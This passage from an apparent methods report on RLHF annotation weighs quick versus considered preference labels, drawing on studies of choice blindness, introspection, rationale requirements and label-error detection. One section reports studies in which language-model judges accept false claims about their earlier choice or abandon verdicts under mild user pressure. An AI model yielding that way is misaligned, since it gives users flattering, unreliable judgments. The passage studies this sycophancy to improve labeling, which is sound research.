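No participant re-rated a conversation straight away, so there is no baseline for how much ratings vary by chance. Five of the eight participants said at the start that they mostly or completely trusted advice from language models. If their first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, random inconsistency alone would make more of their second ratings lower than higher.

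The interviews are more useful for explaining why people changed their minds. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Rereading the original answer would not have revealed this. Another participant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy and credited "more time to sit with it", but he had also consulted several research papers in the meantime. Gebreegziabher and colleagues attribute the changes to checking, seeing how the advice worked out and recalling the original conversation, rather than to time alone.

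A delay can also let an earlier influence wear off. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice about other people's dilemmas. Most first discussed one dilemma with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything, while a control group read a fixed AI-generated text. Right after the conversation, the chatbot users gave more weight than the control group to personal goals such as achievement, relative to duties towards others. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved a new dilemma and no chatbot. So if annotators rate a conversation just after having it, a later verdict may differ because the conversation has stopped affecting them, even if they haven't thought any more about the answer.

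The Suez annotator's change of mind fits the information explanation best, because she looked up the year. A developer could test this by varying time and information independently. Some annotators would get a few seconds beyond reading time and others several minutes, and half of each group would see the correct year printed beside the answers. Nobody would have a search engine. If seeing the year is enough to make people choose A, a fact-checker could achieve the same result for less money than longer sessions. If people with several minutes choose A even without seeing the year, some of them may have known it and needed time to remember it.

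### Models that reason before answering

A developer who uses language models as labelers can ask for a verdict immediately or after written reasoning. The effects of having more time and of having to state reasons are harder to separate for a model than for a person, because a model does much of its extra reasoning in text.

In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of asking, but with opinion questions instead of pairs of answers. Ten models chose from options such as "agree" and "strongly disagree" on subjects like free speech and surrogacy. Each model answered every question five times directly, five times after reasoning, and five times after reviewing its own reasoning.

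Reasoning made nine of the ten models slightly less consistent. The researchers scored consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical answers every time. GPT-4o scored 0.92 when it answered directly, 0.90 after reasoning and 0.89 after reviewing its reasoning. A score of 0.92 means two answers to the same question differed on average by about a third of a step on the scale. The largest drop was in a small Llama model, which went from 0.92 to 0.82, where the average difference is about seven tenths of a step. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a model can take a different line of reasoning each time and reach a different answer.

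Reasoning also changed how opinionated some models were. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is extreme, GPT-4o rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and Qwen 2.5 from 0.36 to 0.54, while a large Llama model fell from 0.79 to 0.69. These are averages over hundreds of questions, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the changes. However, the measure counts a refusal as neutral, so some of the increase could come from models refusing less often after reasoning.

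These models are now old, and their opinions on surrogacy are weak evidence of how well current models judge a chatbot's answers. The small reasoning model in the *TrustJudge* experiment did judge answers, but less consistently than an ordinary model, possibly because of its training. Neither result is a good reason to avoid reasoned verdicts, but a developer shouldn't assume that reasoning makes verdicts more stable.

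She can test this on her own labeler, since repeating a verdict costs far less with a model than with a person. For each of a few hundred pairs, she could collect 20 direct verdicts and 20 reasoned ones, showing each answer first half the time. If the majority verdict often differs between the two sets, and more often than between two sets collected the same way, reasoning has changed which answers the model picks. She would still need some pairs whose correct verdict is known to learn whether the change is an improvement.

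## What changes when people must write down their reasons

Writing down reasons could change an annotator's verdict in at least three ways, even if she gets no extra time. To say what is wrong with answer B, the Suez annotator may have to check its date. She may also start to favour qualities that are easy to describe, preferring a clear list to a pleasant tone. And if the form shows her earlier click on B, she may look for reasons to justify that choice.

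Each effect would produce a different pattern of conflicts. If writing makes people check their choices, considered verdicts should move towards the correct answer, mainly on pairs where one answer contains a mistake the annotator can find. If writing makes people give more weight to what is easy to describe, verdicts should also change on pairs without mistakes, and the change may wear off once the annotator stops analysing her reasons. If people write to defend a quick choice they can still see, conflicts should be rare, whether or not the quick choices were good.

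### Having to find the evidence

The best evidence for checking comes from research on search engines. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version, workers gave only a judgment, while in the other they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version, and the researchers compared their judgments with those of TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, analysed the same experiment in more detail.

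| | Judgment only | Judgment and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of one worker, three levels of relevance | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five, relevant or not | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers, relevant or not (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time for experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers ignored the quotations in calculating these figures, so the gain came only from requiring them. The figures are not fully consistent. A kappa of 0.61 means that two workers gave the same relevant-or-not judgment on about 80% of pages. If each was right only 65% of the time, both must have been wrong on about a quarter of the pages, which is hard to reconcile with a majority of five being right on 84%. Every measure was better with quotations, but the true gain for one worker may not be exactly 15 points.

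The two extra seconds apply to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, who were 8% of the workforce but did about half the work. Newer workers needed longer to get used to quoting. Kutlu and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which three trusted annotators took twice as long to judge film reviews when they marked the phrases that supported their verdicts. They had to mark enough phrases to make a convincing case, while the web workers needed only one passage.

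Some of the gain may come from a change in who did the work. Both versions paid five cents, so people who wanted to click at random had a reason to avoid the one that required quotations. Kutlu and colleagues checked whether experience explained the difference, using the 43% of the data they still had, and found that it didn't. Accuracy was higher with quotations among both experienced workers (78.5% against 63%) and newer ones (74.7% against 61.5%). But experienced workers can be careless too. If the requirement mostly drove careless workers away, it improved the dataset without changing anyone's mind, and it would produce no conflicts between one person's two verdicts.

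RLHF annotators usually write comments in their own words, and the evidence that such comments improve accuracy is weaker. According to Kutlu and colleagues, Chang and colleagues (2017) found that asking workers to justify their image labels didn't by itself make the labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify an answer and then reconsider it after reading an argument for the opposite one. That generally raised accuracy, but spending the same money on more plain labels raised it further. One plausible reason copied passages help more is that a worker has to look for a supporting passage before copying it, whereas she can write "well explained and helpful" about almost anything.

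An annotator can show that a page is relevant by quoting one sentence, but no single sentence can show that the whole page is irrelevant. Some workers who had to support a "not relevant" verdict just entered "N/A". An annotator comparing chatbot answers would have the same trouble with omissions. She could quote a wrong year, but not a drug interaction that a medical answer fails to mention. A form that requires quotations should therefore be better for catching false statements than omissions.

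The quotations also helped reviewers correct other workers' mistakes. In another version of the task, reviewers saw the first worker's judgment and quotation, and could confirm or change the judgment. One worker had marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but had quoted a passage offering rescue dogs for adoption, and the reviewer corrected the judgment. The first judgments were wrong on 22% of pages. Reviewers reduced this to 4% and introduced no new errors. The researchers also tried discarding judgments whose quotations didn't resemble anyone else's. This raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%, but a later study by some of the same researchers found that it lowered accuracy.

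### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Relevance to a search is something people can point to. Taste is harder to explain, and there the act of explaining can change the preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. (The second group's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts', according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, a blog post.)

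In another experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute is close to what a detailed annotation form requires. Wilson and Schooler think it moderates people's judgments, so the options seem more alike. On an annotation form, this would produce more ties and near-ties, which a developer could easily mistake for careful neutrality.

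Experts are a questionable standard for judging jam, since people aren't wrong to like a jam that experts don't. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and used people's later satisfaction as the standard instead. They showed 43 female students two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, two of which were photographs of cats. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and, left alone in the room, picked one to take home.

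Of the students who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 of 21 (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had. The researchers phoned the students an average of 25 days later and asked whether they still had their poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The students who had written reasons were less satisfied, with an average standardised score of −0.26, compared with 0.26 for the others (p = .02).

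The students' notes suggest why. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), but the numbers were closer for the art posters (1.59 against 1.20). The opinion implied by a student's notes also correlated strongly with her ratings (0.93 on average). Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of the art posters was harder to put into words. The students adopted the opinion their notes supported, and returned to their usual taste once they stopped analysing it.

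This is a small experiment, and the 32-point difference in choices has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 54 points. The explanation is also incomplete. It predicts that students who wrote reasons and took a humorous poster would regret it, and they were the least satisfied. But the 14 who wrote reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than those who took one without writing reasons (−0.10 against 0.23), which the explanation does not predict.

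Writing down reasons may change people's judgments less when they know the subject. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who wrote reasons gave the art posters an average of 5.56 out of 9, against 7.39 for those who didn't. Among students who had taken more art courses, the averages were 6.50 with reasons and 6.25 without. With so few students, this difference in effect between the two groups could be chance (p = .10), but it agrees with an earlier experiment on political attitudes, where analysing reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics but not the views of those who knew a lot.

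Wilson and colleagues don't think giving reasons always does harm. People can probably explain quite accurately why they like a can opener, because there are only a few plausible reasons and most of them are real. Answers to a question about the Suez Canal are more like the can opener, while condolence messages are more like the Monet. Suppose an annotator quickly picks a short, warm condolence message over a longer one. When she has to write an evaluation, she notes that the longer message mentions the funeral, offers practical help and is well organised. She can think of nothing to say for the short one except that it sounds sincere, so she scores the longer one higher. In this case, her quick choice would be closer to what she, or the person receiving the message, would want.

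That is an extrapolation from posters, but a developer could test it by asking for another quick choice a few weeks later. An annotator who changed her verdict because she found a wrong date in an answer should still reject that answer. If she changed it because she had listed merits that were easy to describe, she should tend to go back to her first choice. Having her write down her reasons more often probably won't help, since Wilson and colleagues mention an experiment in which analysing reasons four times changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once.

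### Explaining a choice that somebody has switched

The students in the poster experiment wrote their reasons before they rated anything, but annotators often click first and explain afterwards. Experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice, show that such explanations can have little connection to the choice. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, and sometimes secretly switched the faces before asking for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. When they missed a switch, they could give detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar experiment with samples of jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even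 when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to RLHF annotation. Fifty people on the recruitment platform Prolific each saw 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from an Anthropic dataset, displayed side by side, and selected the better answer in each pair. On half of the trials, a second page then showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of these trials per person, the page showed the answer the person had rejected.

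Participants objected in 18 of these 200 trials, so 91% of the switches went undetected (95% interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people didn't object to any of their four switches. Their justifications for the switched answers were indistinguishable in length and writing time from those for answers they had actually given.

In one trial, a participant chose between two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and picked the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

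Wu used language models to work out which answer each justification described, then checked the results by hand. In 42 trials, the justification described the answer on the screen, as in the Lucifer case. In 69, it described the answer that the person had really chosen. In 71, it was too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). So 62% of the justifications that could be matched to an answer described the original choice. The people who wrote those may have worked from memory and barely looked at the page, but they still had some idea of what they had liked, which is hard to reconcile with the view that their first choice meant nothing.

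There are other reasons for not objecting. The second page showed only one answer and no "A" or "B" label, so participants had nothing to compare it with. Some may have suspected a fault in the website and carried on. Nine people who never objected during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. The answers were also short, unfamiliar and apparently often similar in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time (guessing would give 50%). People probably forget which answer they chose more easily if they hardly preferred it. Professional annotators who can see both answers throughout might notice far more switches.

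Wu concludes that annotators construct their preferences while answering, and that the resulting labels may be unstable. The experiment can't show how unstable they are, because nobody made the same choice twice. Ordinary annotation software also records the click without switching anything afterwards. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but that tests the effect of wrong labels rather than how common they are. The switched trials do show that people will readily give a normal-looking justification for an answer they rejected a moment ago.

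Justifying an answer may even make people like it more. Wu cites a 2014 experiment in which people who had received the wrong face preferred it in later choices. If the same happens with chatbot answers, an annotator who has to defend a careless click will be more likely to repeat it in a retest, which would inflate her test–retest agreement just as remembering her answers does.

### Models that can see their first answer

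Wu also tried to mislead fifteen language models acting as judges. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

The models could look up what they had said, because their explanations were still in the conversation. When Wu repeated the test with only an "A" or "B" in the first turn, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. The largest reported jump was for DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted the claim less often, and six objected almost every time with or without their earlier reasoning. Wu suggests that some models were checking the claim against the text of their explanation, while others went back to the answers themselves.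 In either case, a model that objects may only be reading the conversation accurately, so its objection doesn't show that it has a firm preference.

Mild pressure was far more effective than a false claim. When the user correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said the other was much better and the model should reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models that received this test properly.

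Without pressure, a model may hold on to its first answer too firmly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it answer again. Sometimes its first answer was visible, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank or agreed with it.

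The model did more than copy the answer it saw. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one on a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, it corrected the error 74.5% of the time. However, the answer's stated source mattered. When they told the model that the visible answer to the latitude question came from a different model, it gave a different answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when it saw no answer (31.3%). When its first answer was hidden, the model also overreacted to advice against that answer, changing its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated accuracy justified.

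GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. All of these models are old now, and questions about latitude have a right answer, so the exact rates may not carry over to a current model comparing two condolence messages. A developer who wants a model's considered verdict as a check on its quick choice can easily avoid this problem by asking for the verdict in a new conversation that doesn't contain the choice.

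### What the annotator can see when she writes

When an annotator can see her choice while justifying it, the justification is weak evidence for that choice, because she would probably have written something similar for the other answer. An evaluation she writes before choosing, or later without seeing her choice, is a separate measurement because it can contradict the choice.

To see how much this matters, take the earlier audit example, where quick choices match the annotator's stable preference 80% of the time. Suppose she writes an ordinary justification whenever the choice matches her preference, and also in 91% of the cases where it doesn't, which is how often Wu's participants let a switched answer pass. The probability that a choice with such a justification is right is then

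0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.91) ≈ 0.81

So the justification raises the developer's confidence in the choice from 80% to only 81%. Now suppose that the annotator instead writes a separate evaluation, which reports her stable preference 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of those in her quick choices. If the evaluation favours the same answer, the probability that the choice was right rises to

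(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 0.97

If the justification favours the other answer, the probability falls to 31%. The 91% is only a rough guide, since people might notice their own misclicks more readily than a switched answer on a page that doesn't show the alternative. But even if people wrote an ordinary justification for only half of their mistaken choices, such a justification would raise the probability to only 89%.

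Justifications can still be worth collecting. If a comment quotes a wrong date, the developer can check it, whichever answer the annotator clicked. The dog-adoption reviewers could correct a bad label because they could see the quotation and had no choice of their own to defend.

Even when an annotator can't see her earlier choice, writing may lead her to favour whatever is easiest to describe, as the students with the posters seem to have done. The form should therefore ask for an overall verdict both before and after the written evaluation, and the developer should keep both. The developer can measure how much annotators defend their earlier choices by showing half of them their click while they write and hiding it from the rest. If conflicts are much rarer among those who can see the click, many of their written evaluations defend it.

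## Spotting likely conflicts in ordinary annotation data

Most projects collect only one verdict per pair, so they have nothing to compare a quick choice with. They may also record a short comment, a few scores or the time taken, and a developer can use these to find pairs where a conflict is likely. She has to go back to the annotator to confirm that there is a conflict.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example of a person who, through fatigue or distraction, marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another. Someone who saw only the "false" answer couldn't tell whether the annotator had slipped or believed it.

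Some datasets happen to contain second verdicts, and looking for them takes little effort. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the ratings were at least 15 points apart. The more widely used preference datasets lack such repeats, which is partly why they chose PRISM. Exact repeats are also likely to be simple exchanges like greetings, so they are weak evidence about harder pairs.

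### Comments that contradict the choice

If annotators write a comment with each choice, the developer can have another person or a language model read the comment, without seeing the choice, and identify which answer it favours. The developer flags the pair if that is the answer the annotator rejected.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and models judge literary style, has a codebook that would suit this job. Coders treat "Version A" and "Version B" as arbitrary labels, list each criterion a rationale mentions, record the writer's attitude to each version separately, and copy out a phrase or two as evidence. Readers of annotators' comments also need a "can't tell" option, because some comments are too vague to match to either answer, as many were in Wu's choice-blindness experiment.

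Hiding the label doesn't blind the reader if the justification states the verdict. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that about 92% of justifications stated which response was better, usually in the first sentence. A reader who sees that sentence is only copying the label. The developer should cut the verdict but keep any reason attached to it, since nearly half of these statements contain the word "because". This will sometimes leave little text, as annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) wrote justifications of only 10 to 50 words.

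Readers can infer an annotator's label very accurately when the comment is clear. In *e-SNLI* (2018), people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their answer. A small neural network that saw only the explanation recovered the label 96.8% of the time. The paper warns that one explanation can fit different labels. "A woman is a person" explains both why "a woman is in the park" implies that a person is there and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park". Comments on chatbot answers are probably harder to read, since an annotator can list two faults in an answer and still prefer it.

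Even a reader who is right 95% of the time produces many false flags, because most comments match their labels. Take 1,000 pairs where the comment really favours the other answer in 5%:

- true mismatches flagged: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5
- matching comments flagged by mistake: 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

That makes 95 flags, of which about 48 are false. The reader misses only two or three real mismatches, but a developer who reversed every flagged label would introduce as many errors as she fixed. If real mismatches made up 1% of the pairs, only 16% of the flags would be right. At 20%, the figure would be 83%.

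A second reader helps if the two make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would agree in flagging about 45 real mismatches and only two or three false ones. In practice, the same muddled comments will confuse both readers, so the gain will be smaller.

Experiments with real labels have produced a similar mix of true and false flags. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs for the same kind of task as *e-SNLI* and explained every label. At least a month later, they read all the explanations with names removed, including their own, and judged whether each made sense. They stood by 88.6% of their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it stood by their explanation, and 129 of 878 labels met that test.

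GPT-4 then scored how well the explanations supported each label. Of the 100 most suspicious labels, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. The other 83 errors were further down the list. When GPT-3.5 scored the same explanations, only 21 of its top 100 were errors, so the choice of model matters a lot. Both models are old, and a current one might do much better.

This is useful evidence because the annotators were rejecting their own work, but it doesn't test blind reading, since GPT-4 had access to the labels. The annotators had also just read their colleagues' explanations, which may have changed some minds.

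In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used language models instead of comments to find labels that might be wrong. Several models relabeled 640 examples from four datasets, where each label recorded whether one text was factually consistent with another. Two experts then judged every example on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. The published rates imply that the original label was wrong in 28% to 62% of these disagreements, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident, it was wrong in over two thirds.

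The experts didn't check examples where the models agreed with the label, so the study can't show how many errors the models missed. Its tasks also had right answers. When a model and an annotator choose different condolence messages, the disagreement may only be a matter of taste, which is a good reason to have the model read her comment instead of judging the messages itself.

Comments can reveal some suspicious labels, but a comment that matches its label is only weak evidence for it, because people readily write fluent justifications for answers they never chose.

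### Slips of the mouse

If an annotator means to click Response 1, clicks Response 2 by mistake and then writes "Response 1 is better", her judgments don't conflict, and the developer only needs to correct the label. The developer can find some of these slips without a reader by comparing such statements with the labels, which is another reason to search for the statements before cutting them.

Other mismatches come from a misunderstanding or an outdated label. Aralikatte, Gantayat and colleagues (2017), in *Fault in your stars*, had three people read 8,600 reviews of Android apps and assign stars without seeing the originals. For about 20% of the reviews, the new rating fell in a different category (good, neutral or bad) from the original. Only 487 reviews, or 5.7%, switched between good and bad. The others moved into or out of the neutral category, where a reader can easily be off by a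 star.

One reviewer called Instagram "the best in the world" but gave it one star. The researchers suggest that some new users confuse one star with five. Others may have liked an app, then rewritten their review after a bad update without changing the stars. In their survey, 65% of app users said they never updated the rating when they updated the review. Annotation software that lets people edit a comment but not the label they clicked could cause the same problem.

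A run of mismatches from one annotator in one session is more likely to come from a misread scale or swapped columns than from repeated changes of mind. Careless reading can also cause mismatches. One PRISM participant gave 47 and later 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and Ghafouri and colleagues think the participant hadn't read the reply properly when giving the 47.

For a single pair, the simplest test is to ask the same annotator for another quick choice some days later, without showing her the first. If she slipped, she should usually pick the other answer this time. If her quick and considered judgments really conflict, she should usually make the same choice again. Suppose that slips and real conflicts are equally common among the mismatches, and that quick choices match her stable quick preference 80% of the time, as in the earlier audit example. If she repeats her original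 choice, the probability of a real conflict rises from 50% to

(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.80

### Attribute scores and the overall choice

Some annotation forms ask for an overall choice as well as scores on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. A developer can flag pairs where the chosen answer scores lower on every listed quality. No weighted sum of these scores with positive weights could explain such a choice.

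A flag would treat some consistent trade-offs as contradictions. If the Suez annotator scores the plain answer higher for accuracy and the fluent one higher for readability, she can consistently choose the fluent one by giving readability enough weight, as in the loan example, though a developer may dislike that priority.

Choosing a fluent answer with a wrong date may break the project's rules. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines tell annotators to settle trade-offs by putting instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Under those guidelines, the choice is a mistake, and the remedy is to train the annotator better. The developer should count such cases separately from conflicts.

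The list should include only qualities where more is better. HelpSteer2 annotators also score answers for verbosity and complexity, but a long answer can score high on verbosity because it is padded. Leaving qualities out is also a problem, because an answer could lose on every listed quality and still deserve to win for being funny. A language model classified 5.9% of the HelpSteer2 justifications as mentioning style, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive.

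This flag will rarely appear, because people's overall impression of an answer influences their scores for specific qualities. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) showed annotators answers that a model had written for a different question. Such an answer deserves low marks for relevance, but it can be just as fluent and factual as any other. The annotators had trouble judging these qualities separately from overall quality. Someone who already prefers an answer may therefore score it higher on every quality. That would help explain why such contradictions were so rare in MultiPref, and it means a low count doesn't show that conflicts are rare.

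The same study found that factual errors had little influence on overall scores. An annotator who notices a wrong date but chooses the answer for its fluency will appear to have made an ordinary trade-off. For factual questions, it makes sense to review every pair where the chosen answer scored lower for accuracy, even if it scored higher on everything else.

### How annotators read the answers

Annotation software can also record what people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces PreferRead, a dataset in which 300 participants judged 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, so the researchers could reconstruct the order in which each person read the prompt and the two answers, and roughly how long they spent on each word.

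In 54% of trials, participants went back to something they had already read. They returned to the answer they eventually chose more often than to the one they rejected (38.4% against 25.4%), perhaps to check their decision. In about 18% of cases, they went back and forth between the two answers, which the researchers call a loop.

Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, and looping was more common among those who disagreed. A developer who counted every return to an answer as a sign of doubt would mix up the two patterns. Annotators who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed.

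These differences are fairly reliable but too small to be much use in judging any one label. With about 3,000 judgments, the published test statistics for re-reading and looping imply correlations with agreement of about 0.06. They also concern agreement between different people. Nobody in the study judged the same pair twice, so we don't know whether looping predicts a conflict between one person's own verdicts. It plausibly could, since someone torn between two answers might choose differently next time, but that would often be ordinary inconsistency.

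The skipped text is more useful for explaining conflicts. Participants often skipped the ends of answers. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one, though some of these were words like "a" and "the", which people read without stopping on them. If the chosen answer has a mistake in its last paragraph, the annotator may find it only when she has to write an evaluation. But on average, people who covered fewer words were no more likely to disagree with others, so skipping alone is a poor reason to distrust a label.

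Mouse tracking slows people down, and some participants complained about it. A simpler version would record only whether the annotator scrolled to the end of each answer. This wouldn't detect skimming, but it would identify pairs where she couldn't have seen the last paragraph of an answer.

### Unusual response times

Raw response times mostly show who reads fast and which answers are long. To remove both effects, the developer can fit a simple model:

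log(time) = annotator's usual level + b × log(number of words) + remainder

Here b measures how much more time people take on longer text, and the remainder shows whether this choice was unusually fast or slow for this person. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) used a similar model, with separate levels for each annotator and each video, to estimate that automatic suggestions cut labelling time by 23%.

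Suppose an annotator normally spends 110 seconds on a pair totaling 400 words, and her remainders have a standard deviation of 0.6. A choice after 20 seconds has a remainder of log(20/110) = −1.7, which is 2.8 standard deviations below her average, so it gets a flag. A colleague who spends 20 seconds on every pair of that length gets no flags, because that speed is normal for him. The developer therefore also needs to check each person's average against a realistic reading speed.

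Very long times are also suspicious. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) describes an annotation project in which people took about 150 seconds on average, and two annotators' scores differed by more than two points in 8.4% of cases. It reports that these large gaps often came with very short times and identical scores for several answers, or with times over 1,000 seconds. An annotator who takes 17 minutes may have left her desk, so it is safer to treat such a time as missing than as a sign of careful thought.

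Response time is the least reliable of the signs discussed here, and its main advantage is that most software already records it. A moderately slow choice shouldn't be flagged, because the pair may be close or the annotator may be careful. Fast choices are a little more informative, but many are fast because the choice was easy.

### Where to send second looks

The developer can use the flags to choose which pairs get a considered verdict, but a flag alone shouldn't change a label unless the annotator plainly names the other answer in the comment. It is reasonable to send every flagged pair for a second look, along with a random sample of unflagged pairs. Without the random sample, the developer learns how often the flags are right but not how many conflicts they miss.

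The original annotator should be the one who judges a doubtful label again. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimated which labels in an Anthropic dataset were making a reward model favour length or flattery, then had four people judge those pairs again. The answers were shuffled and the original labels hidden, which is good practice. But the four were not the original annotators, so their verdicts could show that a label was doubtful, but not that an annotator had contradicted herself.

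Flagged and random pairs should also go into one queue in random order, because an annotator who knows that a pair was flagged may look for a reason to change her mind.

Here is an invented budget for 2,000 pairs, assuming each considered verdict costs $3. The comment flags follow the earlier base-rate example, and each pair counts only under the first sign that applies.

| Group | Pairs | Second looks | Considered verdict opposes the label |
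|---|---|---|---|
| Comment favours the other answer | 190 | 190 | 100 (53%) |
| Chosen answer scores lower on every quality | 10 | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Unusually fast for that annotator | 100 | 100 | 24 (24%) |
| No flag | 1,700 | 200 | 20 (10%) |

The 500 second looks cost $1,500, compared with $6,000 for all 2,000 pairs. Finding a reversal costs about $7 among the flagged pairs and $30 in the random sample, so flagging saves money. But if 10% of all unflagged pairs would reverse, there are another 170 reversals, and the flagged pairs contain 130 of about 300, or 43%.

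That share is uncertain because it depends on only 20 reversals. The 95% interval for the unflagged rate runs from about 7% to 15%, so the flags may have caught from a third to just over half of all reversals. Even if none of the 200 random pairs had reversed, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or about 25 missed reversals.

Some of these 300 reversals are slips or ordinary inconsistency. Repeating the quick choice, as described above, helps identify the slips, but measuring how much divergence remains after subtracting noise requires the full audit with retests.

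The results also show which signs to keep. If unusually fast choices had reversed 10% of the time, like the unflagged pairs, the developer could have dropped that flag and spent the $300 on a larger random sample. She should also check which answers the reversals favour. If they mostly favour the shorter answer among flagged pairs but split evenly in the random sample, correcting only the flagged labels would push the whole dataset towards shorter answers.

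## Deciding which verdict should count

A developer can't tell from a conflict alone which of the two verdicts is right. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), who gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it back at various prices. Other students chose between a mug and the same sums of money. Everyone could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. The gap is hard to justify, but it doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers too little.

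The conflict rate is just as symmetrical, so it can't show whether quick choices or considered verdicts are more accurate. In the earlier audit example, error rates of 20% for quick choices and 10% for considered verdicts led to conflicts on 26% of pairs, and swapping the two rates would give the same figure. Retests can't show this either, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer would make the same choices again.

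To choose between the two verdicts, the developer needs either a standard outside them or a decision about whose judgment has authority. The standard could be a fact that anyone can check, an expert's finding, or what later happened to someone who followed the advice. In the Suez case, the year is enough. For a larger dataset, she could give a fact-checker 50 conflicts over factual questions, without saying which verdict was quick and which was considered. If the considered verdict is right in 36 of them (72%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 83%), she has good reason to side with considered verdicts on similar questions, though this will still settle more than a quarter of the conflicts wrongly.

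Even a clearly more accurate method loses many conflicts. If considered verdicts are right 80% of the time and quick choices 70%, with independent errors, the probability that the considered verdict is right when they conflict is only

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.63

### The case for the considered verdict

The main argument for the considered verdict is that the annotator notices more. Extra time helped people reject false headlines, and having to quote a web page seems to have made workers judge it more accurately. But noticing more only helps if she weighs what she notices sensibly, and the students who wrote about art posters seem to have given too much weight to whatever was easy to describe. Some faults also can't be found by reading the answer, however long she spends on it.

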